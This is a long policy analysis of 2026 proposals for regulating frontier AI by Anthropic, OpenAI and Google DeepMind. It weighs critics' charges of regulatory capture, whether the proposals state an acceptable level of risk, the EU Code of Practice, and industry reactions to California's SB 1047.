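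Exempting small developers also has a safety drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and customise, because these could end up with few guardrails. Hassabis's plan would cover such models if they scored highly enough on the benchmarks, so he can't give Anthropic's answer about small companies.

Finally, an exemption determines who pays for regulation but does not stop the remaining companies from influencing the regulator. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the agency would depend heavily on them for data and experienced staff. Unlike the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could enter the market, an AI safety agency would only assess whether models were safe, but incumbents could still press it to adopt tests that their own models pass easily.

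The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic's framework would crush start-ups, but a poor one to the broader charge of regulatory capture. The two sides may also disagree less than they appear to. In October Sacks wrote that some of the draft bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), so part of the dispute is about where to set the threshold. Anthropic could raise it, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a higher threshold would miss some dangerous models.

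### Asking for a law instead of acting

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents another challenge from Sacks, who argues that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. A company that asks for a law gets credit for its concern immediately, while the duties it would impose may not take effect for years, if ever. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

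Amodei replies that voluntary action isn't enough, because a single company that abandons its commitments can endanger the public. He also says Anthropic has already acted, and writes in his November essay that it has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and InfoCom reports that more than 100 others are due to follow.

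These are real costs, if Amodei describes them accurately. But his account of why Anthropic competes makes its motives harder to judge. He calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. The strategy works best for a company that is ahead, and Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In his review of the essay, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. If commercial success helps safety, Anthropic can justify almost any commercial decision on safety grounds, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether safety was the motive.

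### Too much left to the developers

Other critics want the government to do more than the companies have requested. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) accuses the industry of welcoming regulation only when it has designed the rules itself.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes the more detailed case in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI says that no existing law or proposal "requires that a developer's safety practices adequately address the risks", and lists six minimum conditions for a federal framework. The table compares these conditions with the companies' June proposals, combining the two conditions about who sets standards.

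| ARI's condition | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Standards are mandatory, and government rather than developers has the final say over them | The law requires assessments and reports, but each developer writes its own safety framework | Much the same, and developers explain why the remaining risk is "appropriately managed" |
| Models must pass a substantive evaluation before release | Evaluators review developers regularly, not before each release | CAISI eventually tests the most capable models, but a developer may ignore its advice |
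| A fair, clearly defined procedure can restrict or stop deployment | Several options, mostly after a listed violation | No power for CAISI to block a release |
| Government provides independent assurance until it can approve private assessors, and can always step in | Private evaluators from the start, perhaps public ones later | CAISI tests models, and private auditors check companies' practices |
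| Federal law displaces state law narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Federal law displaces state laws on the same risks |

ARI slightly overstates the gap, since OpenAI's blueprint and one of Anthropic's options could both lead to penalties for inadequate safeguards. But Anthropic's option relies on a finding by the developer or a private evaluator, and OpenAI doesn't say who would judge. ARI distrusts this arrangement because all three leading developers have "walked back or worked around" their own commitments over the past two years. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would also let a developer pay its evaluator, as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluator's independence.

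Mowshowitz has a similar worry about the risk reports that Amodei wants to require. He finds Anthropic's existing reports useful, but asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. He doubts that a law could describe such a report in a way that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, arguing that bank supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties.

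Some critics would go further than ARI. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) propose a new expert agency that would require safety tests, promote competition and protect data. Its duty to promote competition might make it harder for incumbents to capture. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, which would set the acceptable risk from such systems at zero.

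Anthropic's best reply to ARI is that officials can abuse a broad power to block products. ARI shares this concern, saying that penalties shouldn't depend on "political whims" and that any restriction needs clear rules. But ARI would limit officials with a public standard, whereas Anthropic's limits on discretion would prevent them from acting on their own finding of danger. ARI's approach seems better when government scientists find a serious danger that the evaluator missed, but it depends on a good standard. ARI's conditions refer to "adequate safeguards" and "substantial risks" without defining how much risk is too much, so a careless administration could meet them with a weak standard.

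Amodei's November proposals are closer to ARI's position than the June framework was, because they include a wider power to stop training and release. They would also let states go further than federal law in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm caused by its negligence. But authorised private assessors could do the testing instead of government agencies, so a private body might still make the first judgment about risk. Amodei continues to reject a ban because authoritarian countries might build the technology first, and because he thinks it can be built safely and will bring great benefits.

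### The case against government limits

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, President Trump dismissed the industry's calls in posts on Truth Social. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he asked when industry leaders had ever sought regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called warnings of a destructive AI takeover a "hoax".

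One possible answer to Trump's question, from the theory of capture, is that industries sometimes ask for regulation they expect to control. But Trump's prediction conflicts with Sacks's, because the same law can't both bankrupt Anthropic and protect it from competition, although a weak law might protect it and a strict one might ruin it.

The White House's National Policy Framework for AI makes a more careful case for keeping government out. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Existing agencies would oversee AI in their own sectors, and industry would lead on standards. This has clear advantages for a general-purpose technology, because a bank regulator knows which lending errors matter and a medical regulator knows which diagnostic errors do. A single limit on the underlying model could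 be too strict for most of its uses and still miss the dangerous ones.

The harm caused by delay is another reason for regulatory restraint. An official who approves a model that causes a disaster will take the blame, but nobody can identify the patients who die because an official held back a model that would have helped find a cure. Regulators therefore have an incentive to be too cautious. Sacks says the US aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products, and predicts that China would win if AI developers had to wait for similar approvals.

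Open models make approval especially difficult, because a developer can't recall the weights after people have copied them. A regulator that couldn't correct an error after release could easily refuse any model it was unsure about. Customers could then download a foreign model instead.

Amodei himself has made one of the strongest arguments against early limits. In his June essay, he cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He says this is why Anthropic first asked only for transparency. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to act on, but someone who finds the evidence less convincing could use his earlier reasoning to argue for waiting longer.

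The companies have reasonable replies to these arguments. A bank regulator can't do much about an anonymous person who uses a model to design a virus. Liability helps, but Amodei says regulation has to supplement it, and no company could compensate the victims of a large epidemic. He also argues that tighter export controls would preserve enough of the American lead over China to allow more caution. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to improve the next one is much shorter than the years of delay Sacks fears. Sacks's comparison applies better to the compulsory pre-release tests in Hassabis's plan.

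I think the case for sector regulators is persuasive for most uses of AI, but weak for the few harms that could spread before any sector regulator could respond. The administration hasn't fully followed the hands-off approach, since it restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June without a statute written for the purpose. If officials will intervene anyway when alarmed, they should have written limits that companies can read in advance.

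### What would count as evidence of sincerity

Costly actions are better evidence of a company's sincerity than published essays, because a sincere company and a strategic one could publish the same essay at little cost. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, and that either kind would call for regulation 90% of the time. Hearing the call should leave the observer's estimate that the company is sincere at 50%. If the company then supports a bill that would cost it a lot of money, which the observer expects from 60% of sincere companies and 20% of strategic ones, the estimate should rise to 75%.

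People can have several motives, and those in the same company can have different ones. Amodei may believe what he writes in his essays while Anthropic's lobbyists protect its revenue. A proposal made for selfish reasons can still be good, since a company might profit from a law that also prevents an epidemic. Comparing the company's conduct with what it asks governments to do is therefore more useful than guessing at its motives.

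A company that names a probability of a given harm, or a definite standard, can be held to it. A strategic company would prefer words like "appropriate", which it can interpret later. A severity figure alone, such as the $1 billion in damage in Anthropic's draft bill, doesn't limit how likely that damage may be. Not stating a level of risk is weaker evidence of a company's motives, because an honest company may think that nobody can estimate the probability yet.

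A company's support for regulation says more about its motives when it backs specific, binding text that would place a new burden on it. The text matters because a company can support regulation in general and still oppose every bill. The burden has to be new because a company that has already built expensive safeguards loses little when the law requires them, while its competitors may lose a lot. Giving up a benefit is more informative. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed and OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for some catastrophic harms. A company can also damage its relations with the government by opposing a bill. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic irked the White House by lobbying against a federal bill to preempt state AI laws.

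A company's requests should be roughly consistent over time and across essays, private meetings and state capitols. It is a warning sign if an executive publicly requests a government power that the company's lobbyists oppose. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a claim from unnamed sources that Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, though that objection may concern the form of the power rather than its existence. The Los Angeles Times quotes Altman's October remark that he favoured a "lighter touch" and that the world should accept "some bad things happening". This is hard to reconcile with the tone of OpenAI's September request, but it doesn't flatly contradict it, since any risk threshold above zero accepts some harm. Companies may also change their minds for good reasons, and a change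 is more credible when it follows new evidence and makes the company's own position less comfortable.

Accepting a limit once it is imposed is probably the hardest kind of evidence of sincerity to fake, because a real restriction costs a company money immediately. A sincere company could still reasonably go to court over an order that was arbitrary or aimed at it alone, while supporting limits that apply to everyone. The test is whether it complies in the meantime, and whether it asks for a better rule or only for the restriction to be removed.

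## Whether the proposals say how much risk is acceptable

None of the companies' proposals sets a probability of harm above which a developer may not release a model. Most use a word such as "significant" or "appropriately" and leave others to define it. The wording still matters, because some phrases set a test that a model could fail, while others only require the developer to explain something.

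### The wording in each proposal

Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act if a developer's own assessment or an independent evaluation found that the developer's models "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite their safeguards. Because penalties can follow from that finding, this comes closer than the other proposals to a standard expressed in words. Anthropic defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to significant death, injury or damage, but it doesn't define what makes such a risk "significant". A significant risk is presumably larger than a material one, since the word would otherwise add nothing, but the evaluator would have to guess how much larger.

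Amodei's own essays use the word "unacceptable" instead. An official has to decide whether a risk is unacceptable, and the word itself doesn't help with that decision.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would "explain why any residual risks are appropriately managed". "Managed" describes the developer's conduct more than the size of the risk, and a company can conscientiously manage a very large risk. OpenAI adds that assessments should fit the context in which a developer deploys the model. That's sensible, because a model available only through monitored accounts is less dangerous than the same model offered as a free download, but it also leaves the developer to judge how much the context matters.

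OpenAI's September post differs in that Lehane asks governments to establish the "shared safety bars", so he can fairly say that supplying the level himself would defeat the purpose. But he doesn't say what the bars would measure, which could be the probability of disaster, a model's capabilities, or the quality of monitoring. His call for "capability-based" regulation suggests something closer to a capability threshold than a risk threshold.

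Hassabis would eventually require models to "pass" the standards body's assessment protocol. The protocol would probably have a definite pass mark, but most likely a benchmark score rather than a level of risk. He is less specific about when stronger action would be taken, saying, for example, that the system could tighten "if the seriousness of the situation demands".

In its June 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum asked what level of risk is acceptable and left the answer to "appropriate governance structures".

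The table shows each text's specificity, from 1 (some role for government) to 4 (a number), and its power (observe, advise or block).

| Text | Words for the risk or the decision | Specificity | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Between 2 and 3, since the key word has no definition | Block in some versions, fine in others |
| Amodei's second pacing essay, November 2026 | Unacceptable risk to society | 2 | Block, including training |
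| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Residual risks "appropriately managed" | 2 | Advise |
| Lehane, September 2026 | "shared safety bars" | 1 as written, 3 or 4 if governments set the bars | Not stated |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Models must "pass" a protocol | 2 | Advise at first, block once compulsory |
| Frontier Model Forum report, June 2025 | "appropriate governance structures" | 1 at most | Not stated |

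Some of these placements are debatable. OpenAI's blueprint could be a 3 because it includes a duty to "implement appropriate safeguards", but it doesn't clearly require anyone outside the company to agree that the safeguards are appropriate. No proposal reaches 4 on any reasonable reading. Amodei's November essay would give an agency the widest power in the table, with one of the least informative tests. Ball's complaint about the administration's informal licensing would apply to an agency with that combination of power and test.

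### Figures that look like limits

The proposals contain numbers, but these are not risk thresholds. Anthropic's figures of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, $500 million in revenue and $1 billion in research spending determine which developers are covered, so a developer can exceed them with harmless models or fall below them with dangerous ones.

The EU has already had trouble with such a figure. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI assumed that the strictest duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations might soon cover hundreds of models, and suggested updating it, among other remedies.

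The other figures come from state law. Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document announced in May 2026, includes the law's figures, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

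These amounts set how large a harm must be for the definition to cover it, not how likely it must be. A model with a one-in-two chance of contributing to 51 deaths and a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so both meet the size requirement, and a regulator could distinguish them only by the words "foreseeable and material". An attack that killed 40 people and did little damage would fall outside the definition, however likely it was.

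OpenAI has two such definitions. The dollar figure for severe harm in its Preparedness Framework, the older voluntary policy, is hundreds of times higher than the one in its compliance document. OpenAI explains that the voluntary policy reflects its own evolving practices and may define catastrophic risk differently. Neither definition specifies what chance of such a disaster the company would accept.

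### One model under each proposal

Suppose a qualified evaluator examines a new model with its safeguards in place and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the model will contribute to an attack that kills 50 people and does over $1 billion in damage. (The damage is included because 50 deaths fall just short of "more than 50".) The expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years on average. Almost every year would pass without an attack, but an attack would kill 50 people at once.

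If the law set a numerical limit, checking this estimate against it would be quick. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the model's estimated risk would be ten times too high, and the developer would need safeguards that removed 90% of the remaining risk. With a limit of 1 in 100 a year, the developer could sell the model immediately.

Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator publishes the estimate in its review of the developer's risk report. If the evaluator also calls the risk significant, the agency can seek remedies that range from a fine to restricting access to the model. If the evaluator gives only the figure, someone has to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is significant. Under the option that confines the agency's discretion, the agency may not act on "its own assessment of risk", and a developer's lawyers would surely argue that calling a figure significant is such an assessment. Anthropic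 doesn't settle the point. Two evaluators could also agree on the figure but disagree about whether it is significant, which would undermine the framework's promise to hold equally capable models to the same standards.

OpenAI's blueprint is easier to apply, at least until release. If CAISI itself had produced the same estimate, it would report the figure and recommend changes. The developer would publish the finding, explain why it considers a 1 in 1,000 chance appropriately managed, and decide whether to release the model. The blueprint is harder to apply after release, because OpenAI wants penalties for developers that fail in their safety obligations but gives no example of an inadequate explanation. An enforcer who thought 1 in 1,000 was far too high could not cite any passage in the blueprint to support that view.

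Lehane's September post would require the developer to slow down or stop if the model failed to meet a standard set by governments, so the acceptable level of risk is undefined until governments set that standard.

Under Hassabis's plan, the estimate of 1 in 1,000 would affect the result only if the standards body made such estimates part of the test. He mainly describes tests of the model itself, but the estimate also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to carry out an attack and how well the company monitors its customers. The standards body could include these in its protocol or test capability alone. Once the system was compulsory, a failing grade would keep the model off the US market.

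Amodei's November proposal would let the authorities stop the model if they found the risk unacceptable, and they could defend either decision. The Forum doesn't propose any government action.

The Forum's warning about "risk creep" applies to this model too. Suppose five developers each offer two models as risky as this one, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one attack is then about 1 in 100 a year, and expected deaths rise to 0.5 a year. The relevant violation in Anthropic's framework concerns all of a developer's covered models together, so each company would be responsible for a combined risk of roughly 2 in 1,000 a year. That is better than judging every model alone, as OpenAI's pre-release evaluations and Hassabis's test would. But no proposal assigns anyone to add up the risk from all five companies and compare it with a limit, even though the public faces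 the total.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice comes closest to making companies state how much risk they accept. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most capable models and commits signatories to a sequence of steps.

1. They estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk (Measure 3.4), a category that includes large-scale dangers such as biological weapons. An estimate may be a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros, but it may also be a single word such as "moderate".
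2. They define criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify them (Measure 4.1). For the main risks this means a series of measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may add estimates of risk.
3. They apply the criteria with a safety margin, to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that attackers get around.
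4. They proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable (Measure 4.2). Otherwise they have to add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and then assess it again.
5. They send the EU's AI Office a report with a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which the justification would fail (Measure 7.2).

Measure 4.1 therefore requires the company to write its own standard. The European Commission also asks signatories to describe whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, and through what process, but a company may presumably answer that they have no influence.

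The Code still improves on the Seoul commitments, under which companies also set their own thresholds. A signatory to the Code has to justify its criteria to a regulator, include a margin for error, and apply the criteria to the overall risk from a model as well as to each danger separately. Its statement about when its reasoning would fail is particularly useful because it gives officials something definite to watch for. But only the tiers have to be measurable, so a company can carefully measure whether its model has reached a capability and then call the remaining risk "acceptable" without defining the word. In the worked example, it could record the 1 in 1,000 chance as "unlikely" and the 50 deaths as "high" impact. It would then have to defend its decision to proceed, but it would not have to state a limit.

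### How the companies answered Measure 4.1

OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for each of three risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control. It says it estimates the severity and probability of harm in these areas and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it doesn't publish those levels. Its approach to harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, is still exploratory, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

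OpenAI's safety margin is more concrete. The company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This precaution probably burdens the company, because stronger safeguards then apply earlier. But it concerns what the model can do. Once the safeguards are in place, OpenAI describes the remaining decision as a matter of sufficient safeguards and "appropriate safety margins".

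Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, intended to meet the requirements of SB 53 and other regulations, shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic describes a tiered system for evaluating capabilities in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The announcement does not give an accepted probability for any of them.

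An earlier Anthropic policy gives some idea of why. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared companies' 2025 safety frameworks with the Code. It interpreted Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 as setting a qualitative boundary of acceptable risk through capability thresholds. Anthropic had admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It kept a list of biological and chemical capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, and shared it only with selected organisations. Such a list could help an attacker, which is a good reason to keep it secret. That reason applies much less to an accepted probability, which would be of almost no use to an attacker.

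Google has one framework, while the other two companies have separate documents for compliance and voluntary policy. Frontier Risk tentatively welcomes this. A single framework should at least make it easier to find out which rules Google follows. Under those rules, a model is acceptable if it has reached none of the company's capability thresholds. A model that has reached a misuse threshold is acceptable if, among other things, Google DeepMind judges that its safeguards have brought the remaining risk "to an acceptable level". This definition is circular, although the company lists what it will consider, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model and how often similar harms have occurred. Google may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks, but it doesn't explain how it would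 weigh the two.

Version 3.1 also added thresholds for "significant" harm, set below the existing ones for "severe" harm. Frontier Risk approves of the earlier warning, but points out that Google doesn't explain how the two words differ in practice. Google's framework uses "significant" to describe how bad the harm is, whereas Anthropic's proposed trigger uses it to describe the risk that a catastrophe will happen. A legislator who borrowed the word from both companies could easily write a law that used it in two senses.

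A published number isn't necessarily a risk threshold either. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's company, set two numerical limits. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied either number to a specific threat or safeguard. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions and each refusal is independent, someone who asks 20 of them has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that answer brings anyone closer to a weapon depends on the question, which the 1 in 20 figure doesn't measure. OpenAI's and Google's descriptions of dangerous capabilities are more useful, even without numbers.

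### The case for leaving the number out

The best defence of the companies is that the science isn't yet advanced enough to put a number on acceptable risk. Google DeepMind gives this as its reason for relying partly on subjective analysis. When Anthropic discussed the Code in 2025, it wrote that the industry was still working out best practices for assessing these risks, and that different risks need different methods.

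In the worked example, an evaluator who reports a 1 in 1,000 chance may be unsure whether it is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If both are equally likely, the average chance is about 1 in 200, and expected deaths are 0.25 a year, five times the original figure. Under a legal limit of 1 in 500, the model would pass if judged by the evaluator's middle estimate but fail if judged by the average. A statute would therefore have to specify both the limit and which summary of the evaluator's uncertainty to compare with it.

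Experience would not quickly reveal a bad estimate. If the true chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, there is a 99% probability that ten years will pass without one. If the chance is 1 in 100 a year, the probability is still 90%. A decade without an attack would therefore hardly help anyone tell which figure is right, and the model will be obsolete long before then. Aviation's numerical limit works partly because engineers can test individual components thousands of times and combine the results, which nobody can do with terrorists' intentions.

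A statutory number could do harm under these conditions. Courts would have to choose between experts whose risk models are equally untestable, and the number might give the public unwarranted confidence. I think this is a strong argument against Congress writing "1 in 10,000" into law now and blocking every AI model with a higher estimated risk.

Uncertainty about a model's danger is a much weaker argument against stating any standard at all, because it doesn't make anyone uncertain about how much danger they are willing to accept. A person can decide not to accept more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a given disaster while having little idea whether a particular model is above or below that limit. They would then want more evidence or a larger margin, and could use the limit to judge how much they need.

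A legislature that distrusts numbers can write its standard in words. State legislators have tried "unreasonable risk", and the federal FRONTIER Act has its own standard. Another option is ALARP, which weighs the cost of each further safeguard against its benefit. Suppose a filter would halve the chance of the attack in the example, preventing 0.025 expected deaths a year. If the filter costs $100,000 a year, that is $4 million per expected death prevented, and the developer would struggle to justify refusing to add it. If it costs $1 billion a year, the figure is $40 billion, and refusing looks reasonable if only deaths are counted. A regulator could get both answers right even if the estimate was wrong by a factor of five. But ALARP requires only worthwhile reductions, so a model could satisfy it and still be too dangerous to release. Older industries usually combine it with an upper limit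 for this reason.

Legal terms can also take years to define. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents. An AI standard could face the same delay, though Congress could make this less likely by including worked cases like the one above and saying which of them a developer is not allowed to accept.

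Alternatively, lawmakers could require each developer to state its own limit. Developers would need no new scientific knowledge to do this, since each release already implies a limit. An example in the EU's Code pairs percentages with damage in euros, which would be a suitable format, although the Code uses it for estimates rather than limits. If one developer accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of the attack and another only 1 in 100,000, a regulator could ask the first to explain the difference, and could later adopt one of the figures as the limit for all developers.

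Companies would have reasons to resist publishing a limit. After an attack, a victim's lawyer would cite the accepted probability in court, and a firm that had stated an honest figure might look worse than one that had used a vague word like "appropriate". Requiring every frontier developer to publish a limit would remove some of that disadvantage, and Congress could specify that publishing one is not in itself evidence of negligence. The limit could go in the risk reports that Anthropic wants the law to require. Beside each assessment of the remaining risk, the developer could state the highest level at which it would still have released the model.

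## What the companies did about state bills

California's legislature in 2024 and New York's in 2025 passed bills barring developers from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill, and New York replaced its ban with disclosure duties. Both bills set a standard of acceptable risk that courts could enforce, so the companies' reactions are a good test of their later calls for governments to set risk thresholds.

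### The ban in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in February 2024. Its final text (California Legislature, 2024) applied mainly to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of computing power to train. A developer could not release such a model, or use it for anything besides training, evaluation and legal compliance, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

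This standard is stated in words, which makes it a 3 on the specificity scale. It also applied to the risk itself, unlike OpenAI's later phrase "appropriately managed". A company that followed all its own procedures could still have broken the law if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

The legislature didn't define "unreasonable", so a court would have had to interpret it. For a related duty, to take reasonable care, the bill gave courts four factors to consider: the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. Comparing developers with each other could have lowered the standard for everyone if the whole industry was careless, but the bill made all four factors "relevant but not conclusive".

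California's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against any violation, even before a model had harmed anyone. Fines for breaking the ban required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

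If the attorney general's experts had thought a model was too dangerous and the developer's auditor had disagreed, the attorney general could have taken the experts' evidence to a judge. Under the "cabined discretion" that Anthropic suggested in 2026, an agency in the same position could not act.

The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the coverage thresholds. Because the bill had so many provisions, a company that opposed it didn't necessarily object to the ban.

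### What the developers wrote about SB 1047

Anthropic (2024) did not support the original bill but offered to support an amended one. In a letter of 23 July, Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, agreed that developers spending over $100 million on a model should have to publish a safety plan, but wrote that "the state should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could act before a catastrophe only if a company failed to publish or implement its plan, made false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer whose inadequate plan had materially contributed would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

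Dempsey's main reason was that nobody yet knew which safeguards worked. Anthropic had spent months writing its Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. A new state agency with no experience building frontier models might require the wrong things. Holding companies responsible for results would let them use what they knew and change their methods quickly.

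That is a good argument against a fixed list of safeguards, but a weaker one against a ban on unreasonable risk, because such a ban would have let companies choose their methods. Dempsey also wrote that companies sceptical of catastrophic risk could decline to guard against it "at their own peril", but people outside those companies would bear most of the risk.

The legislature then dropped a proposed enforcement agency and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. In a second letter, dated 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain.

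This was qualified support for a bill that contained the ban when it passed a week later. Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, did not list the ban among the bill's benefits. He praised the published safety plans, the clearer liability and the incentive to improve safety research. He still worried that auditors would have to judge "reasonable care", and he said the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm could lead to overreach.

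Anthropic therefore had doubts in 2024 about a power much like the one it proposed in June 2026. But Amodei also told Newsom that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, and gave aerospace as an example of a mature industry where such rules work. He called for aviation-style regulation less than two years later. His earlier statement makes it less likely that Anthropic invented its explanation for the change of position afterwards.

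OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the same day Amodei wrote to Newsom. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Wiener that biological and nuclear risks were national security matters and that the federal government had the expertise to handle them. He thought states would compete with the federal government for the few experts. He also feared that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

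Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, though Kwon did object to giving enforcement duties to the attorney general and the new board. Kwon did not discuss whether "unreasonable risk" was a good standard. He also listed three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed. As he described them, they would support the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor), research resources and AI education, and none would limit the risk from a model.

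Two press reports say Google wrote to express concern about the bill, but neither gives Google's view of the ban. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*, a CalMatters report, quotes Google as telling lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing AI. The other, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, attributes a similar complaint to Meta.

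### The trade associations' attack on the standard

Trade associations criticised the bill's wording more directly than OpenAI did. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, on behalf of itself and other groups, including TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Ronak Daylami, who signed the letter, asked whether releasing a model could ever be "reasonable" if its developer could not completely rule out that someone else would later cause critical harm with it. She compared developers to engine makers who had to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around their engine.

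The bill's text addresses much of this. It barred only unreasonable risk and excluded harms that a developer's model hadn't caused or materially enabled. And engine makers sell a component whose behaviour is mostly fixed, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help with a weapon. Anthropic's July letter made a similar point about laptops.

Daylami's complaint about uncertainty was stronger. A developer would have had to decide whether a risk was reasonable before any court had ruled on a comparable case. That would have been especially hard for a company that published a model's weights, since it couldn't recall them if a judge later disagreed. Worked examples in the statute would have helped, as would official guidance with some legal protection for developers that followed it.

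NetChoice (2024), another trade association, organised a joint letter that objected to the duty of reasonable care and to regulating development instead of misuse. Punishing misuse is fairer to a developer that did nothing wrong, but it won't deter an attacker who expects to die or escape. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of the bill, told CalMatters that the industry was reacting to being held to the standards that apply to almost every other American product.

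Google belongs to CCIA and NetChoice, so it could oppose the bill through them as well as in its own name. The associations' letters are better evidence of what the wider technology industry wanted than of Google's view of any particular clause, because they don't show which members asked for which arguments, and an association can take a position that some of its members dislike.

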